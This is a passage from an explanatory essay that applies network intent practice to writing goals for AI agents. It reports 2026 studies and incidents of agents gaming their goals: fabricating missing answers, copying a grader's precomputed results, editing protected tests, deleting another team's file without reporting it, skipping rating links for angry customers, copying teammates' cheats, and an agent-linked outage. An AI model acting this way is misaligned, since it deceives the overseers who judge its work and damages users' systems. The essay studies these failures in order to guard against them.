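Checking records of real traffic avoids the extra load. *Bridging High-Level Intent and Network Execution* (2026) looks for intent violations in 100.91 million real flow records, which summarise the traffic between pairs of addresses. But a call that the network refuses may never produce a flow record.

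Complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure, but they are slow and sparse. If the network refuses 10,000 people and one in 500 complains, the operator gets 20 complaints, perhaps spread over several days and easy to miss among the usual ones. People who expect poor service at a stadium may not complain at all. Drive tests, like the one in Delhi, record what a caller would experience, but they need vehicles and staff and cover only certain routes at certain times. Szilágyi recommends collecting data from users' devices and apps and matching it with network data. This would cover more people, but it needs app makers' cooperation and raises privacy questions.

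Checking a KPI that was left out of the objective takes less work, because the network often collects it already, but the choice of statistic matters. In the HAProxy experiment, median delay barely changed with the larger models, from 11.9 to 12.1 milliseconds, but 99th-percentile delay rose from 17.7 to 49 milliseconds. An operator who checked only the median would have missed the problem, as would one who checked the 99th percentile against a fixed limit of 100 milliseconds. Comparing the 99th percentile with its earlier level would have revealed it.

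The controller might also make worse decisions without the withheld KPI. Chauhan and Pendyala suggest that where delay matters, the controller should reduce the traffic to faulty servers instead of removing them, but it cannot judge how much to reduce the traffic without delay measurements. A withheld KPI also stops being independent if engineers keep revising the objective until that KPI looks good, because they are then optimising it themselves, only more slowly. Reserving a few measurements for occasional audits would postpone this.

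Per-user floors can show when the same people keep getting bad service. Suppose 10,000 people attend every match and the intent lets 5% of them have poor calls each night. If poor calls were spread at random, the chance that a particular person had them four matches in a row would be about 6 in a million, so the operator would expect to find nobody. Finding 300 would be a strong reason to investigate. Some would have old phones or seats behind concrete, so comparing each person's record with the period before the controller took over would help. The operator has to store individual histories to do this, and someone whose phone never connects may not have one.

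The operator could also set an alarm for unexplained improvements. Clemm and colleagues already want assurance software to assess the size of an action's effect, and the software could flag effects that are too large as well as too small. Suppose the controller gives video calls more capacity, and a model predicts that the share of packets arriving on time will rise from 91% to 94%. If it rises to 98% with the same crowd and no new equipment, an engineer should find out why before the loop builds on the result. Smaller crowds or real improvements would cause many of these alarms, and each alarm would take an engineer's time. The method also needs a reasonably good prediction, and it would miss a controller that improved the figure a little each night or used the loophole only to stay just above its target.

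IntentContinuum's lower limit on response time works somewhat like such an alarm, although Akbari and colleagues added it to save resources. If the application began rejecting requests instantly and the monitor counted those rejections as responses, the average response time could fall below 1 second and trigger a violation. But the software treats a low response time as a sign of spare capacity, so the language model might take resources away from an application that was already failing.

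## What network practice suggests for giving goals to AI agents

AI agents are language models that plan and act through software tools. They receive goals much as closed loops receive intents. Someone states the desired result, and the agent works out the steps. Some lessons from writing and checking network intents may therefore help people write goals for agents. How much they help depends on how agents go wrong, which several 2026 studies measured in models that had finished training.

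### How often agents game their goals at work

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users wouldn't want. In one, an agent has to complete several tasks and save the answers, but the file for one task is empty. The agent can read the program that will grade its work, which checks only that every task has an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read that program and then made up a summary of the article that should have been in the empty file.

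In another setting, a customer-service agent is supposed to end every conversation with a link for rating its performance. A model counts as gaming to the extent that it omits the link more often for angry customers than for friendly ones. This exploits the same loophole as disconnecting a slow phone to raise the average data rate.

Every model gamed its task at least sometimes in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often and the two Claude models least. All these models are now old, but the study also compared four pairs of open models before and after further training, mainly by reinforcement learning. The later versions gamed their tasks 32% to 170% more often. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others, possibly because much of the training consisted of coding problems.

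*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on longer jobs, such as searching logs or building a data pipeline. Each job had an honest solution as well as shortcuts. The share of cases in which a model took a shortcut ranged from 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5) to 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero). One job was to extract certain entries from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps when done honestly. OpenAI's o3 finished in two steps by finding a file of precomputed answers that belonged to the grading software and copying them.

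Thaman also made the jobs harder, with more data and tighter limits, but left the same shortcuts available. The rate rose for all 13 models. The two that had scored zero reached 1.8% and 1.2%, although either increase alone could be due to chance.

Agents may behave differently if they know that no honest solution exists. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave three models seven software repairs, each with a real bug and a test that no correct repair could pass. The test files were off limits. Some runs included a message that another agent had edited the tests, and others included a forged permission to edit them. Agents edited the protected tests in 3 of 202 single-agent runs, all among the 52 with a forged permission. In many of the other runs, the agent alerted a person or stopped. However, the opening message in every run stated that the tests contradicted themselves and that editing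 them was out of scope. Agents that have to discover the contradiction themselves might do worse.

The most recent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models, including these:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
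| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that each model worked through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five attempts at each variant. In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in a shared store of software builds. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Gray Swan's definition of cheating is broader than specification gaming because it also covers tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary. The figures are also imprecise, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5.

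Gemini 3.8 Flash has the worst result in the table, but it edited the protected tests in only 1 of its 54 runs in Zhang's study. The rate evidently depends on the task and the instructions as well as the model, so an operator can't use a single published figure to predict how an agent will behave in a network.

### Agents that repair cloud systems

Cloud operations resemble network operations more closely than most of these tests do. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can repair 20 faults in business applications running on Kubernetes. A repair passes only if service stays healthy under fresh traffic for three minutes after the agent stops. The repair must also survive events such as a restart, leave protected data intact and stay within the permitted scope. These further conditions rule out shortcuts such as emptying a queue of waiting work or switching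 off the traffic.

The best agent passed 64.3% of the time. The failed runs include wrong diagnoses and incomplete repairs, so the failure rate doesn't measure how often agents gamed the task. Fu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which coding agents with incomplete instructions for running software exceeded a limit on their actions in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs.

The best-known incident at a cloud company is disputed. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) used Amazon's Kiro coding agent to make changes. According to a Financial Times report summarised in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, four people familiar with the matter said the agent concluded that it needed to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour outage, mainly in China.

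Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and said any tool or manual change could have caused the same problem. It said the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. Kiro normally asks for authorisation before it acts, but Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

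Accounts of later outages on Amazon's shopping site also differ. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal document first cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone later deleted the reference. Amazon said that only one incident involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer inaccurate advice based on an outdated internal wiki.

The two accounts of the AWS outage are compatible, since the agent could have chosen the deletion and its permissions could have allowed it. Neither account includes the agent's instructions, so we can't tell from them whether the agent met its goal as written. The incident is therefore evidence for limiting permissions, but not for specification gaming.

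Larger collections of incidents have similar gaps. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by Reward Hacking in the Wild, contains 3,607 unverified user reports, of which software labelled 622 as destructive actions and 217 as reward hacking. The true share of reward hacking is probably higher, because users are more likely to notice a deleted database than a misleading score.

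### Reading the goal back

Before starting, an agent could tell the user what it will count as success, what it expects to change and what it has assumed. Lumi does something similar for network intents, and Clarify shows operators a case where two readings of a request lead to different results. Agents that receive incomplete instructions often overstep, so letting users correct their assumptions could help. But none of the agent studies above tested this, and the argument rests on experience with networks.

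Reading the goal back once, before work starts, would miss some of the failures in those studies. The agent with the empty file could discover the problem only after starting, and o3 found the precomputed answers while exploring its files. An agent would need to check with the user again when its plan changes in a way that affects the result. Too many questions would defeat the purpose of using an agent, so the user might ask to hear only about skipped steps, new sources of data and actions that are hard to reverse.

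### Letting the agent answer that the goal cannot be met

A feasibility check lets a network controller reject an intent before acting on it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave agents a similar option in the three settings where no honest solution existed. When they told agents to skip any data-entry task they couldn't solve, gaming fell to 7% for Grok 4 and to below 3% for every other model. In the coding settings, agents could enter a command to give up. This worked less well, possibly because an agent that skipped one data-entry task could still finish the others, while an agent that gave up on the coding problem had nothing to submit.

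The wording of the option also matters. In Zhang's study, Claude Fable 5.1 alerted a person in all 53 runs where the prompt stressed that the test files were frozen. When the prompt instead told it to stop if it found a faulty test, it alerted a person in only 6 of 28 runs, though it never edited the tests. Stopping avoids damage, but the operator may not learn why the work is unfinished. The instruction should therefore ask for a reason and for the best result the agent can achieve, much as 3GPP's feasibility check returns a reason and recommends changes.

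This practice carries over well to AI agents, although someone has to check their answers. An agent could also call a difficult goal impossible when it has only failed to find a solution.

### Protecting what the goal leaves out

Frame conditions work at Alibaba because a program compares every traffic path before and after a change. Telling an agent to leave everything else alone is weaker, because the agent has to interpret the instruction and may not follow it. Written prohibitions still help. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the specific exploit available in each setting, gaming fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which already had a low rate. Gaming fell almost to zero in a setting where agents could reach a sales quota by recording invalid sales, but it fell less in the coding settings. The researchers knew which exploits to forbid, and they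 expect a smaller effect in real use, where people rarely know this in advance.

Software can enforce a frame condition if it has an inventory of what the agent could change. In Gray Swan's storage scenario, for example, a program could block the deletion of any file that another team had opened recently. *Incident-Arena* includes similar checks on protected data and the scope of repairs. The approach suits files, accounts and settings, but not things that can't be inventoried, such as a company's reputation or a customer's patience.

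Floors for each user can also be used for other work that affects separate people or items. In the customer-service setting, an agent can raise the average rating by not sending the link to angry customers. Checking that every conversation contains the link would expose this. A company could also require a reply to every customer within two days instead of setting a target for the average reply time. In the experiment, some agents used the loophole that floors are meant to close, but the researchers didn't test floors as a remedy.

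### Limits and measurements outside the agent's control

The strongest evidence for any of these practices comes from Thaman's benchmark. In a second version of the environment, Thaman limited the agents' access to files, protected the grading software, checked each step and randomised intermediate results. The rate of exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of jobs completed correctly barely changed (83.2% to 82.8%). Protecting the grading software alone reduced exploits by 41.5%, and limiting access to files reduced them by 36.9%. Thaman expects such measures to become less effective as models get better at finding subtle exploits.

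Limited edits had a similar benefit when language models wrote programs for cloud systems. For agents that operate a live system, designers can divide actions by risk. In *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, restarting a service adds to a measure of risk, but reading the system's state does not. Some actions require the agent to cite an incident it has already reported, and others, such as reading secrets, are forbidden. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) describes a system that restricts agents to set types of action and tries each action in an isolated copy before applying it. The AWS incident shows that such limits depend on someone configuring the permissions correctly.

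The agent also shouldn't control how its success is measured. In *Incident-Arena*, agents can read the applications' measurements but can't alter them, and they can't see the checks that decide the result. Before using a task, Fu and colleagues confirmed that a correct repair passes and that doing nothing fails. They also had other agents try to game the task. A network operator could test a KPI the same way, by asking whether anyone can improve it without improving the service.

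Hidden checks may catch more gaming but also lead to more attempts at it. In Thaman's study, exploits became much more common once a chain of tasks reached its fifth step, the first with a check that the agent couldn't reproduce. Thaman suggests that shortcuts become more attractive when an agent can't verify its own work. However, exploits may have increased simply because the longer chains were harder.

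Catching an exploit may not be enough when agents share their work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. An operator running several agents should therefore remove rejected work from the agents' shared record, not just mark it as rejected.

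### Rewriting a goal about network faults

Suppose a network has 400 open faults on Monday morning, and an operator tells an agent to "reduce open network faults by 30% this week". About 200 new faults will appear during the week, and the agent and the repair crews can fix 250. That would leave 350 the following Monday, a reduction of 12.5%. To reach the target of 280, the agent would have to remove another 70 faults from the count without repairing them. It could merge reports, close some without testing the service, raise the thresholds for alarms or delay new reports until Tuesday.

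The request also has two readings. It could mean repairing 120 of Monday's 400 faults, which is easy, or reducing the total to 280 including new faults, which isn't possible with the present crews. Here the operator wants a smaller backlog and chooses the second reading. A fuller version of the goal might be:

| Clause | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| By 09:00 next Monday, reduce open faults from 400 to 280 or fewer, including new ones. | Repairing old faults while new ones accumulate |
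| Close a fault only when the affected service passes an independent test. Reopen it if the fault returns within seven days. | Closing reports without a repair, or with one that soon fails |
| Do not change alarm thresholds, monitoring, fault categories or the rules for opening reports. Leave all settings unrelated to a repair as they are. | Changing how the network finds and counts faults |
| Repair any fault that blocks emergency calls within four hours. No district may end the week with more open faults than it has now. | Neglecting serious faults or remote places because repairs there take longer |
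| You may restart equipment and reverse recent changes to settings. Ask before you switch off a cell, install software or delete anything. | A repair that causes a larger outage |
| If you cannot meet the target, report the lowest number you can reach and what prevents you from going further. | Making up the difference with false closures |
| The operations team will count faults using test calls and customer reports that you cannot edit. | Editing the records that determine success |
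| Before you start, list the faults you expect to close, the methods you will use and your assumptions. | Acting on a reading the operator did not intend |

The operator should back several of these clauses with access controls. The agent's account shouldn't have permission to change alarm thresholds, and the operations team should keep its records where the agent can't write to them. Some clauses also have drawbacks. Monday's figure stays provisional for another week because repaired faults may return, and a storm could make a district's limit impossible to meet.

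With this version, an honest agent would report that it can reach about 350. The operator could then hire more crews or accept a smaller reduction. With the original sentence, the operator might have received a report of 280 and never learned that the crews were 70 repairs short.

The new version still has loopholes. The agent could postpone useful maintenance because it sometimes causes faults, or run up a large overtime bill.

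### How operators handle trust in agents

Network operators have so far relied mainly on limiting agents' authority. Most agents only recommend actions, and TM Forum usually validates high autonomy one task at a time. Both practices resemble the limits on actions that worked in Thaman's experiment. Szilágyi's proposal for independent measurement programs addresses another part of the problem.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* recommends evaluating agents on whole workflows instead of their answers to separate questions. This would help reveal gaming, because many exploits appear only when an agent can read files, run tools and submit its own results. Operators could use *Incident-Arena*'s approach to extend a task's validation, so that it checks the service after the agent has finished and includes attempts to game the KPI. Human approval can also fail, because a reviewer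 who sees only the proposed action and its predicted effect on the KPI may approve a lower connection limit for the same reason an optimiser would choose it.

### Objections to the comparison

Engineers can list and check the properties they want a network to have, but they can't do this for many of the goals people give agents. Rela could express almost all of the complex changes at Alibaba, but nobody could write a comparable specification for "make our customers happier". This is a good reason not to expect proofs for open-ended goals. Engineers can still list the files, accounts and tools an agent can access, and Thaman's restrictions reduced exploits without formally specifying what each user wanted. Such restrictions would help less against an agent that games its goal through actions its job requires, such as writing to customers. Networks have this problem too, since a controller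 may need to refuse some calls to protect a cell from overload.

Long specifications also have gaps. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found that explicit prohibitions greatly reduced cheating overall but shifted some of it to other methods. Extra clauses may even encourage gaming by making the honest solution harder. When Thaman made tasks harder, exploit rates rose for all 13 models. These findings support keeping the list of prohibitions short, enforcing a list of permitted actions and always giving the agent a way to report failure. They don't justify returning to the original one-line goal, which has all the same gaps and more.

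The objection most likely to grow stronger is that capable models will infer a goal's purpose without help. Gray Swan's results give this some support. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%, and GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8%. A model that cheats this rarely might repair the network faults honestly after reading only the original sentence.

Low rates can still matter when agents do many tasks. If the 0.8% rate carried over to an operator that gave agents 10,000 tasks a month, they would cheat on about 80. Vaid also found that agents that rarely cheat alone usually cheat after seeing a teammate do so, so it is risky to predict a group's behaviour from tests of single agents.

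A model may also understand a rule and still break it. The Decoder describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway. In Thaman's study, models with visible reasoning explicitly justified 72% of their exploits, often on the grounds that the shortcut was more efficient.

An agent can't infer all of the missing information. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) argues that people doing such work draw on local knowledge and shared experience, and that agents can't be relied on to recover these when the written requirements omit them. A capable agent could learn some of this from past decisions and company documents. But if an operator has never decided how many users may lose service to save a given amount of energy, no answer exists yet, so the agent has to ask.
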